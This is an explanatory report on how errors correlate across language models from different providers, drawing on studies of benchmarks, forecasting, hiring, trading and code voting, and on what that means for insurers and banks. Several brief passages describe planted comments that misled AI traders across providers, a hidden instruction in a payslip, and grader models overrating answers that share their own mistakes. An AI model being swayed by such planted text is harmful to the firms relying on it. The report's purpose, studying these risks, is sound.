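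The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence, which means that as failures become rarer, the chance it gives of a second model failing when the first has failed falls towards zero. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves that if some tasks defeat every model, the copula underestimates the rate at which all the models are wrong, by a factor that grows without limit as more models are added. On one set of mathematics problems, Chen found that this rate was about 2.5 times the copula's prediction. A different copula that does have tail dependence also predicted too low a rate, so Chen attributes the gap to tasks that defeat every model.

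The correlation between hidden scores is different from the correlation between failures. With a 2% failure rate, a correlation of 0.3 between failures corresponds to about 0.7 between scores. Chen reports that an earlier version of the analysis confused the two and put the gap at 32 times instead of 2.5 times.

For an insurer, the size and frequency of the worst losses can matter more than the correlation. The earlier pool had about 156 losses in one year out of twenty. Another pool could have the same p of 2%, the same r of 0.05 and the same standard deviation, yet have about 19 losses in almost every year and a loss for every one of its thousand clients about once in a thousand years. Someone who knew only p and r could not tell whether to prepare for 156 claims or for 1,000. Eckhardt and Lee had already questioned whether a single correlation coefficient could capture this complexity.

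### When many firms use one algorithm

The extreme case of shared weakness is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The obvious danger is a rare event that the algorithm handles badly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can also lead to worse decisions in ordinary times.

In the main model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm its competitor can also use. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the human evaluators make separate mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

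Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, but the two would hire better people in total if both used human evaluators. The loss comes from the second hire. If the algorithm overrates two candidates, the first firm hires one and the second firm hires the other. A separate evaluator would have judged the remaining candidates independently and might have found someone better.

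This does not always happen. A much more accurate algorithm is worth sharing, and under one standard model of ranking errors, a second independent opinion has no advantage over an equally accurate shared one. The loss can also be small. In an example with three candidates, the total quality of the people hired falls by about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later proved a limit on the loss in a more general model with any number of firms. When no firm can gain by switching its source of advice on its own, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. This is a worst-case guarantee, so typical losses may be much smaller.

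In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) argue that applicants do better on average under monoculture, because a person with a high score receives offers from every firm and can choose a favourite. They respond to the common fear that someone the shared algorithm underrates will be shut out everywhere by arguing that, if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people find work whether or not firms share an algorithm.

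The firms do worse in this model. When many firms evaluate applicants separately, a strong applicant needs only one of them to recognise their ability, so nearly all of the best applicants find jobs. Under monoculture, one bad score can leave a strong applicant without a job, and a weaker applicant gets it instead. Peng and Garg leave out the possibility that a shared algorithm spreads racial or social bias. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets*, a paper from December 2025, adds that greater correlation between evaluations makes the outcome more efficient for applicants, but can increase inequality if the correlation is higher for one group than for another.

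The assumption of a fixed number of places suits hiring better than lending, since a bank may approve every applicant above its cut-off. Suppose two lenders' tools each wrongly refuse 20% of sound applicants. If the errors are independent, 4% of these applicants cannot get a loan from either lender. That share rises to 8.8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and to 20% if the lenders share a tool. However, independent errors also let more bad risks borrow. If each tool wrongly approves 20% of applicants who will not repay, 36% of them can get a loan from at least one lender when the errors are independent, but only 20% can when the lenders share a tool.

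Raghavan has since taken a milder view of monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that the objection that monoculture shuts people out fails, partly because people compete for a limited number of jobs. They accept that separate algorithms bring in more information than one equally good algorithm. But they argue that firms could combine the separate algorithms into a single shared one that performs at least as well, although it is unclear whether firms could do this in practice.

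That solution would not help an insurer much. The combined algorithm might make fewer mistakes, but every firm that used it would make the remaining ones at the same time.

### The missing number

The theory does not give the value of r for business losses. The difficulty of real inputs is also unknown, and Littlewood and colleagues observe that estimating it for even one input would take many independently developed programs. They conclude that the dependence between systems "cannot simply be assumed, but must be measured".

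Researchers can measure how often AI models make the same mistakes on test questions, but not every such measurement gives r. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two models could choose the same wrong answer every time both are wrong, but still rarely be wrong on the same question.

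Even a reliable estimate of the correlation between errors would not show how correlated losses are. Losses could be less correlated than errors, because firms use models for different purposes and their employees catch some of the mistakes. They could also be more correlated, because a bank's tool makes thousands of decisions a year, enough for its chance errors to largely average out, while the effect of a flaw it shares with other banks' tools does not.

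Claims records would be the most direct evidence, but they could mislead for a long time. In the pool with one bad year in twenty, a ten-year record has about a 60% chance of containing no bad year. In that case, the insurer would see around 13 losses a year with little variation, and would estimate p at 1.3% and r at almost zero.

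## Tests of whether models from different providers make the same mistakes

Researchers can look for shared weaknesses by giving many models the same questions, without waiting for real failures. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models, mostly using answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. One leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford University's HELM, had 71 models' answers to 14,042. They also had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, which gave 1,800 ratings per model.

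For the multiple-choice tests, they measured how often two models that had both missed a question chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing would produce less agreement on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten possible answers, while those on HELM have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than random guessing would predict, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

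These percentages don't show how often two models fail together. The measure is also no use for yes-or-no decisions, because there is only one wrong answer and two models that are both wrong must give it. A bank using two loan tools needs to know how often both approve an applicant who won't repay. Agreement on a multiple-choice test is only a hint that two models go wrong in similar ways.

### What a change of company is worth

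Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to their agreement when the other features stay the same. A shared company added 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. In the résumé test, where they measured the correlation between two models' errors, a shared company added 0.02 to the correlation, too little to distinguish from chance.

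On HELM, two models of average accuracy chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if they came from different companies and about 62% if they came from the same one. Accuracy made a bigger difference than whether the models shared a company. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by 13.5 points, to about 74%. The same increase in accuracy added 5 points on Hugging Face. This is a problem for a firm that wants two good models, because on HELM two good models from competing companies chose the same wrong answer more often than two poor models from one company did.

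The 6.6-point estimate for Hugging Face may understate how much switching providers reduces agreement between models. The regression estimates the effect of a shared architecture separately, at another 7.6 points. Companies often use one architecture for several models, so a customer who switches providers may remove both similarities, worth about 14 points together. Even then, agreement would remain well above the level expected by chance.

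Some pairs of models from different companies made nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the HELM questions, and on those they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. If one model were built on the other, a customer who bought both for safety would have a concentration risk that isn't apparent from the suppliers' names. Comparing the models' answers can help detect such a link when questionnaires miss it.

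Shared mistakes also make models less reliable at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues had a model grade other models' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The overestimate was often largest for models from the grader's own company, so using a checker from another provider should help somewhat.

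### Wrong answers that attract everyone

Random guessing is a low baseline. Suppose the options for the hottest planet are Venus, Mercury, Mars and Neptune. Venus is correct, but most wrong answers will be Mercury because it is closest to the Sun. If three quarters of the models that miss the question choose Mercury and the rest split evenly between Mars and Neptune, two models that both miss it will give the same wrong answer 59% of the time even if they choose independently, which is almost exactly the average on HELM.

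A mistake that every tool makes harms the bank as much as one that two tools share for some special reason. Changing provider won't help if every model tends to give the same wrong answer, but if only certain pairs share it, the bank can look for a better pair.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a stricter baseline. They gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and had each model answer every question five times. For each pair, they looked at the cases in which at least one model was wrong, and counted how often both had given the same wrong answer. To calculate the agreement to expect by chance, they used the other 36 models. If those models' wrong answers mostly coincide, two unrelated models should often coincide as well. The score for a pair is then:

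κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means that the two models always fail together with the same answer. For example, if two models are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 9% of cases and at least one in 51%. Both are therefore wrong in about 18% of the cases where at least one is wrong. If the other models' wrong answers match half the time, the expected agreement is about 9%. An observed agreement of 22% would then give a κ of 0.14.

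That is close to what Tieman and Markou found. When they grouped the pairs by how differently the models write, average κ ran from 0.17 among the most similar pairs to 0.09 among the least similar. Much of the raw agreement on wrong answers may therefore come from wrong options that models in general tend to pick, but some shared failure remains after the correction.

The correction is still incomplete because it allows for popular wrong answers but assumes that each model's chance of error is the same on every question. If some questions are harder for all models, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, two models will be wrong together more often than this baseline predicts, and κ will rise even if they have nothing else in common. Tieman and Markou accept that their score mixes being wrong at the same time with choosing the same wrong answer. An insurer would want to include shared difficulty,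 since it too produces simultaneous claims, but someone trying to find out whether two particular models are related would want to remove it.

*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) uses the same formula with different inputs. Its measure counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, and adjusts for how accurate the two models are. It can also use the probability each model gives to every option, which provides more information than the final choice alone. But its baseline treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. Tieman and Markou report that the two measures rank pairs of models in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 on the eight benchmarks where both apply.

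Another problem with the baseline affects the finding that better models are more alike. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and that accurate models may choose these more often. In the extreme case, the answer key is wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a faulty key. Two excellent models give the true answer to all 20, and the test marks both wrong. Each model also misses 50 of the sound questions, independently of the other, so they both miss only two or three of the same ones. The models will then give the same answer to more than 90% of the questions marked wrong for both, although they share no flaw. For two weak models that each miss 400 sound questions, the figure would be about 40% at most. Someone therefore has to check the questions that accurate models still miss before rising agreement among them can be taken as proof of a growing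 common weakness.

Multiple-choice tests can also mislead in smaller ways. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, which might indicate missing knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the content. Most of the pattern came from one very small model, so letter preference probably explains little of the agreement among large models.

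### Choosing a pair by how the models write

If some pairs of models have less in common than others, a firm might be able to choose a better pair before either model fails. Tieman and Markou tested one way to do this. They collected 50 responses from each of their 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared the texts with a file-compression program. If two texts have many patterns in common, the program can store both in little more space than one. They then corrected for the similarity that remains when the characters are shuffled, so that only similarity in the order of the characters counted.

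On all ten benchmarks, models whose writing differed more by this measure shared fewer errors, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship was modest (average rank correlation −0.22) and statistically significant on only four benchmarks individually. Similarity of meaning did not help identify pairs that fail together. Average κ was 0.14 both for pairs whose responses meant nearly the same thing and for pairs whose responses differed most in meaning.

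A bank could run this comparison without access to the models' internals. But Tieman and Markou did not test whether a pair chosen this way performs better than a pair chosen at random.

### From exam questions to hiring decisions

Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate a labour market with up to 20 firms. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job description and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants randomly and independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interview.

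A single shared model would leave 75% of applicants without an interview, because all 20 firms would interview the same people. Using different models therefore prevented most of this exclusion, but the rate was still far higher than it would have been if the models had judged applicants independently. Not all the exclusions were mistakes, since some applicants were poor matches for the job and 20 perfect evaluators would also have rejected them. Exclusion was somewhat higher when firms used only the latest model from each of five companies than when they used a random mix.

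Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts. The latest models were more alike than a random selection, but the firms made their best hires with them because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

### Three models and 568 forecasts

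Forecasting is closer to a bank's work, because nobody knows the right answer when making the decision. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all settled between 2019 and 2025. Each model gave a probability that an event would happen, and Spiro defined its error as that probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula for pooled risks, three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while Spiro's own estimate is 1.3.

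The training data for some of the models may have included reports of the outcomes, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The correlation was 0.78.

A larger problem is that all three errors are calculated from the same outcome. Two people who know nothing about the questions might write down numbers near 50%, varying randomly and independently by about 10 points. If half the events happen, both people will be far too low on those events and far too high on the others. Their errors will have a correlation of about 0.96, even though the two people share no source, method or bias. So a high correlation can reflect how unpredictable the events were. The résumé test has a milder version of this problem because it compares every model with the same human rating, so any oddity in that rating appears as an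 error in all of them.

Spiro compares the figure of 0.77 with correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research. The comparison is fair only if that research used similar questions and calculated errors in the same way. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

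People who rely on such models could adopt their errors. Spiro looked for this in the Metaculus community's forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but they also moved towards what eventually happened. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence from AI. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it doesn't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than the models and have little reason to copy them, so the result may not apply to someone like a loan officer with a hundred files to read.

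### A test in which Claude and Gemini differed

Other results suggest that some pairs of providers are much less alike. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people put 62 open-ended questions to ten AI systems and rated every response without knowing which system had produced it. The questions covered reasoning, mathematics, coding, conversation, safety and professional knowledge. The raters compared each response with a single reference answer that experts had written and checked.

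For eight of the systems, including ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama, the ratings rose and fell together across the questions, with an average correlation of 0.90. The ratings from Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12 with each other and correlations below 0.20 with those of the other eight. In Spiro's forecasts, older versions of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74.

If the later result applied to mistakes in general, a firm would get far more protection from pairing Claude with Gemini than from pairing two of the other eight. The result would also count against the idea that the best models are the most alike, because raters ranked Claude and Gemini well above the rest.

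But the ratings measure distance from one reference answer, and a correct response can differ from the reference. The eight similar systems scored below 2 out of 5 on average, which on this scale means between "completely" and "mostly" unfaithful. It seems unlikely that GPT-5.2, for example, was mostly wrong about ordinary questions, so the low scores may partly reflect differences in emphasis or presentation. Aledhari and colleagues argue against a simple effect of style, because the gap between the two groups ranged from 0 to 73 percentage points on questions whose references had the same style. But they accept that only a test with several valid references per question could settle this. Two of the eight systems, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, also used the same underlying model, so one of the 28 close pairs did not compare separate models.

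A smaller study, *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), also found that Gemini differed somewhat from other models. It tested five models on 500 prompts involving everyday calculations. The answer patterns of Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated only moderately, at about 0.38 to 0.54, with those of most other models. This suggests that a bank should test the particular pair of models it means to use.

### Trading experiments

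In financial markets, similar decisions can cause losses even if each looks sensible by itself. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Ross, So and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios with different prices, trends and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and true value, and compared what was left. About half of the remaining variation was common to the models, so adding more models could not average that half away.

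More capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more providers does not address the main cause. Their evidence for this is thin, because at most a few of the 21 pairs formed by the seven models share a company. The researchers list only two models from each company, which gives too few pairs to show that the company doesn't matter. The shared behaviour was also not necessarily a mistake, since two good traders might both respond to a trend or to an analyst's opinion.

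Ross and colleagues then simulated markets in which models from one family traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. When the information was accurate, more AI trading brought prices closer to true value. In another version, every AI trader read eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. Prices in markets with only AI traders were five to seven times as far from true value as prices in markets with only random traders. The same comments misled two Claude models and a Gemini model, each in a separate market. This supports the concern that a hidden instruction in a payslip could work on tools from different providers.

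Regulators often worry about herding, in which traders ignore their own information and follow other traders. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, tested whether AI herds less than people do. It repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset, but used four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon instead. Each trader received a private signal about the asset's value that was right 70% of the time, and could see what earlier traders had done. The models followed their own signals in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for people.

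The experiment found less herding, but it also found models from three companies making the same mistake. Hansen and Lee (2026) presented the results for each model under the same title. In one version of the experiment, following the crowd was sometimes the most profitable choice, because earlier trades carried information that the price did not yet reflect. This was true for 37% of the AI traders' decisions, and none of the four models ever followed the crowd in those cases. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received a bad signal, valued the asset at 30 and would have sold at a price of 62, although the asset was worth 83 when earlier trades were taken into account.

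Instructions could change this behaviour. The models herded in 47% of decisions when Hansen and Lee told them how to maximise profit. A shared prompt might therefore make tools act alike when they would otherwise act differently.

Discussing Hansen and Lee's paper at a Dallas Federal Reserve conference, Liu points out in *AI and Financial Stability* that almost all the information available to AI is public. Traders who follow their own signals make different trades only if those signals differ, so two banks whose models read the same news could make the same trade without either copying the other. Hansen and Lee say they did not set out to test the effects of many firms using similar models.

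Models can also react to the same news in opposite directions. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) built markets with five traders from each of three small model families, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and changed only the wording of a company announcement. When the news was about layoffs, adding an explanation raised the share of Mistral traders who placed an order from 14% to 75%. Mistral traders bought and Qwen traders sold less, so the market went from a net 54 sell orders to a net 55 buy orders.

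For news that a company was issuing shares, the wording again changed which models traded, but the reactions nearly cancelled out. Qwen added 68 net sell orders, while Mistral bought more and Llama sold less, so the net total changed by only three orders. In markets where every trader used the same model family, the original text led Mistral traders only to buy and Qwen traders only to sell. A bank that relied on one of these models could therefore have used the other as an alternative.

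The cancellation was unusual, though. In a later experiment with six new events, Li and Bandyopadhyay added one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts. The three families' reactions mostly reinforced each other, and net buying fell for every event under both wordings tested.

### Which models the researchers tested

The tests cover several generations of AI models. These models change quickly, so a result from 2024 may not describe the products a bank can buy now.

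| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Hundreds of models; the résumé test used models up to late 2024, such as Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o mini |
| Hansen and Lee | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Nova Pro |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, run in 2025 |
| Li and Bandyopadhyay | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B |
| Aledhari and colleagues | Ten systems tested from December 2025 to February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
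| Ross and colleagues | Mostly small and mid-sized models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano |
| Tieman and Markou | 38 models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.6 |

Comparing the studies by date does not show whether models are becoming more alike, because the studies addressed different research questions and used different measures of similarity. Kim and colleagues and Ross and colleagues compared stronger models with weaker ones, which is different from following the same providers over time. To find a trend, researchers would have to give each new generation of models the same test.

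The problem persists in newer models. Tieman and Markou included some of the most recent models in the table and used the strictest baseline, and they still found more shared failure than chance would predict. But their result is an average over 703 pairs, which is weak evidence about any particular pair, and the study appeared in September 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since.

### Why the mistakes might coincide

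None of these studies trained models that were identical except in one respect, so their results offer clues about the possible causes but cannot reliably separate them.

One possible cause of shared mistakes is the public text that developers all train on. Spiro found some evidence that models learn human errors from it. Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters overestimated the chances of technological events by 25 percentage points, and the models later overestimated them by the same amount. Across five subjects, the sizes of the human and AI biases had a correlation of 0.87. However, five subjects is a very small sample, and the resemblance disappeared for questions settled after ChatGPT launched.

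Hansen and Lee found that AI traders followed their signals in 99% of decisions when green meant good news and red meant bad news. When the researchers swapped the colours, the figure fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the traders bought on bad news or sold on good news. The instructions were clear, but the models seem to have learned the colours' usual meanings from human writing. Models from any provider that trains on such writing could have the same weakness.

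Some developers also train one model on another's output, which could directly copy the other model's mistakes. Outsiders can't easily study this because companies may not disclose it. The near-identical answers of text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3 could reflect an undisclosed relationship, but agreement that close would fit a shared underlying model better than one model learning from another. The experiments don't estimate how much agreement this kind of training causes.

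Similar methods may also lead models to make the same mistakes. The most direct evidence is the 7.6 points that Kim and colleagues found for a shared architecture, but models with the same architecture are often adapted from the same downloadable model, so the figure may partly reflect common ancestry. Spiro suggests, as do Ross and colleagues, that training on human feedback, in which people's preferences shape a model's responses, might push models towards the same habits. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites research on ten forecasting models tuned to preferences, which together were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. That corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.68, but without a comparable group of untuned models, nobody can tell how much of it the tuning caused.

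Developers may also make their models more alike by working towards the same public benchmarks, though the studies contain little evidence for or against this. Tieman and Markou did find that how two models responded to open-ended prompts helped predict which errors they shared on separate tests, so the similarity extends beyond the benchmarks.

The cause of the shared mistakes affects which second system would best protect a firm. If the main cause is shared training text, a competitor's general-purpose model may offer little protection, and a model trained on the firm's own records might do better. If the main cause is that products are built on the same model, the firm could avoid much of the problem by finding out which model each product uses.

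### From correlated answers to correlated losses

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage money for many clients, to explore the gap between shared errors and shared losses. At the current market shares of consumer chatbots, the agents' opinions are only as varied as those of about two independent investors. If the chatbot market were divided among very many small providers, that number would rise only to 3.5, because Kohli assumes that models from different companies partly share their views.

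In the simulation, these similar opinions mostly do not cause market crashes. An agent that dislikes one share usually buys another, so shared opinions push money into the same few companies without driving down the whole market. The large sell-offs come from automatic rules that make agents sell when prices become unstable or a client's losses pass a limit. Spreading clients across more providers changed the size of the worst sell-offs by only 0.2%. Varying the rules, spreading sales over several days and capping the agents' total trading reduced their size by 63%.

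The similarity of the agents' views poorly predicted the size of the worst sell-offs. Across 240 simulated economies, it explained 12% of the variation, while an index based on the agents' actual trades explained 56% and provider concentration explained none. In a concentrated market, however, an attacker who took over one provider could do about 5.7 times as much damage as in a market with many providers.

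These figures depend on Kohli's assumptions about how agents trade and should not be applied to lending. An investor who overrates one company and underrates another can offset a loss on one with a gain on the other. A bank whose tool overrates variable-rate borrowers has no such offset, because every failed loan is a loss.

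## Experiments on adding a second provider or taking a vote

Models from different providers share only some of their mistakes, so a second model should still help. How much it helps depends on how an organisation uses it. The bank in the loan example has three options. With failover, it sends applications to a second tool only when the first one stops. With routing, it sends each application to the tool that is more likely to judge it correctly, perhaps salaried applicants to one and freelancers to the other. With voting, several tools rate every application and the bank follows the majority.

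| Use | What it needs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Failover | A second tool that runs when the first one doesn't | A cloud, network or model service that both tools depend on |
| Routing | Tools that fail on different cases, and a way to tell the cases apart beforehand | Cases that every tool gets wrong, or no sign of which tool will be right |
| Voting | A majority that is right on most cases | A mistake that most of the tools share |

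Shared mistakes hardly matter for failover. A second copy of the same model in another company's data centre might even be the best backup, because its answers wouldn't change when the bank switched. Routing and voting can help only on applications where the tools give different answers. Researchers were testing voting long before language models existed.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

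Eckhardt and Lee analysed voting among separately written programs, a method engineers call N-version programming. Its supporters expected the programs to fail independently. The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss their work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

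The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the gap was too large for chance to plausibly explain.

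About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different result on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. All the shared faults the researchers had analysed affected programs from both universities, so the distance between the teams had not prevented them. One of the most experienced programmers in the group also made mistakes that others had made.

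Supporters of the method objected, above all Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped to propose it. He wrote that Knight and Leveson's results measured only "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers", and argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method as Avizienis had described it, and that their programs failed less often than the programs in the Los Angeles experiments that published failure rates.

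They also pointed out that the experiment their critics cited had counted identical faults and had never tested whether failures coincided. Two programs can fail on the same input for different reasons, so counting identical faults can miss coincident failures. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. The group that ran it, which included one of the critics, did test for independence and also rejected it.

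More testing might not have solved the problem. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite a 1988 study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused the joint failures. They suggest that the people who write tests may overlook the same cases as the people who write programs. Similarly, a bank that tests two loan tools on the applications its staff consider difficult could miss faults that both tools share.

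In the experiment, voting among three programs still cut the average failure rate by about 94%, from 0.0007 to 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the reduction would have been about 99.8%. A 94% reduction in mistakes would be valuable to the bank, but an aircraft designer who had relied on the higher figure would have a system that failed nearly forty times as often as planned. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability such systems need.

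### The same test with AI programmers

Writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, so N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people starting to experiment with them.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and correct software. They attempted 69 programs, varying the agent, the model and the programming language, and 48 passed the same 200-test entry check.

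On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of these joint failures came from one geometric mistake. To find the smallest circle that encloses three points, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agents, but none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

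Ron and colleagues then formed every possible trio of programs and had each trio vote. The average number of failures fell by about two thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting works well against an outlier like this because two sound programs can always outvote it.

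Voting did not correct the shared mistake. More than two thirds of the trios never failed, but the others failed on about 416 of the million inputs on average. The worst failed on 419, which is also the number of joint failures within each programming language. Almost every trio that failed seems to have contained two programs with the same geometry mistake, and such a trio failed about as often as one of those programs would have alone. If failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed on fewer than one of the million inputs.

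The researchers used a single specification with one correct answer for every input. They note that they did not test network outages or other failures of a running service, so their results apply to voting and have little bearing on failover.

### How much mixing models adds

Ron and colleagues tested only one task, so they could not say how much of the benefit came from using different models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests. They counted a remaining program as reliable only if it passed every test for its problem.

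Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. Groups of five achieved 44% of the gain the researchers calculated for programs that fail independently. The figure was 24% when all five programs came from the same model, so using more than one model nearly doubled the benefit of voting.

Changing the programming language helped a little, but changing the prompt, even to ask for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. A bank that runs one model several times with different instructions should therefore expect much less protection than a bank that uses different models.

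The choice of models mattered more than their number. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures of any pair, and groups of five programs from these two models achieved 69% of the possible gain. Pairs of weak models gained little, and for one such pair, a vote among five programs did worse than the programs did alone.

The models could fall short of independence without having anything special in common. The calculation treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, but Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts joint failures whenever some inputs are harder than others. Nogueira and colleagues partly allowed for this by analysing ordinary inputs separately from extreme ones, such as the largest permitted values. Failures coincided more than chance would predict in both groups, and more strongly on the extreme inputs.

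They also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures had the same cause. The programs relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. Two loan tools could likewise refuse different applicants because of the same underlying mistake, and the tools might look unrelated if someone compared their decisions on only a few hundred files.

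### The ceiling on any combination

No vote or router can give the right answer if none of its models has it. Chen, whose 2026 study covers 67 models from 21 provider families, uses this to set a limit on what any combination can achieve. If every model is wrong on 3% of questions, a system that always passes on one of their answers cannot be right on more than 97%. The 3% is the all-wrong rate. The most that a perfect router could add to the best model is therefore:

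Largest possible gain = error rate of the best model − all-wrong rate

Chen measured both numbers for 15 current models from nine provider families, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | Mixed questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the best model | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| All-wrong rate | 3.3% (16 of 480) | 3.0% (6 of 200) |
| Largest possible gain | 4.4 points | 12.0 points |

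The counts of 16 and 6 are small, so the true all-wrong rates could be anywhere from about 2% to 5% on the mixed questions and from 1% to 6% on the harder ones.

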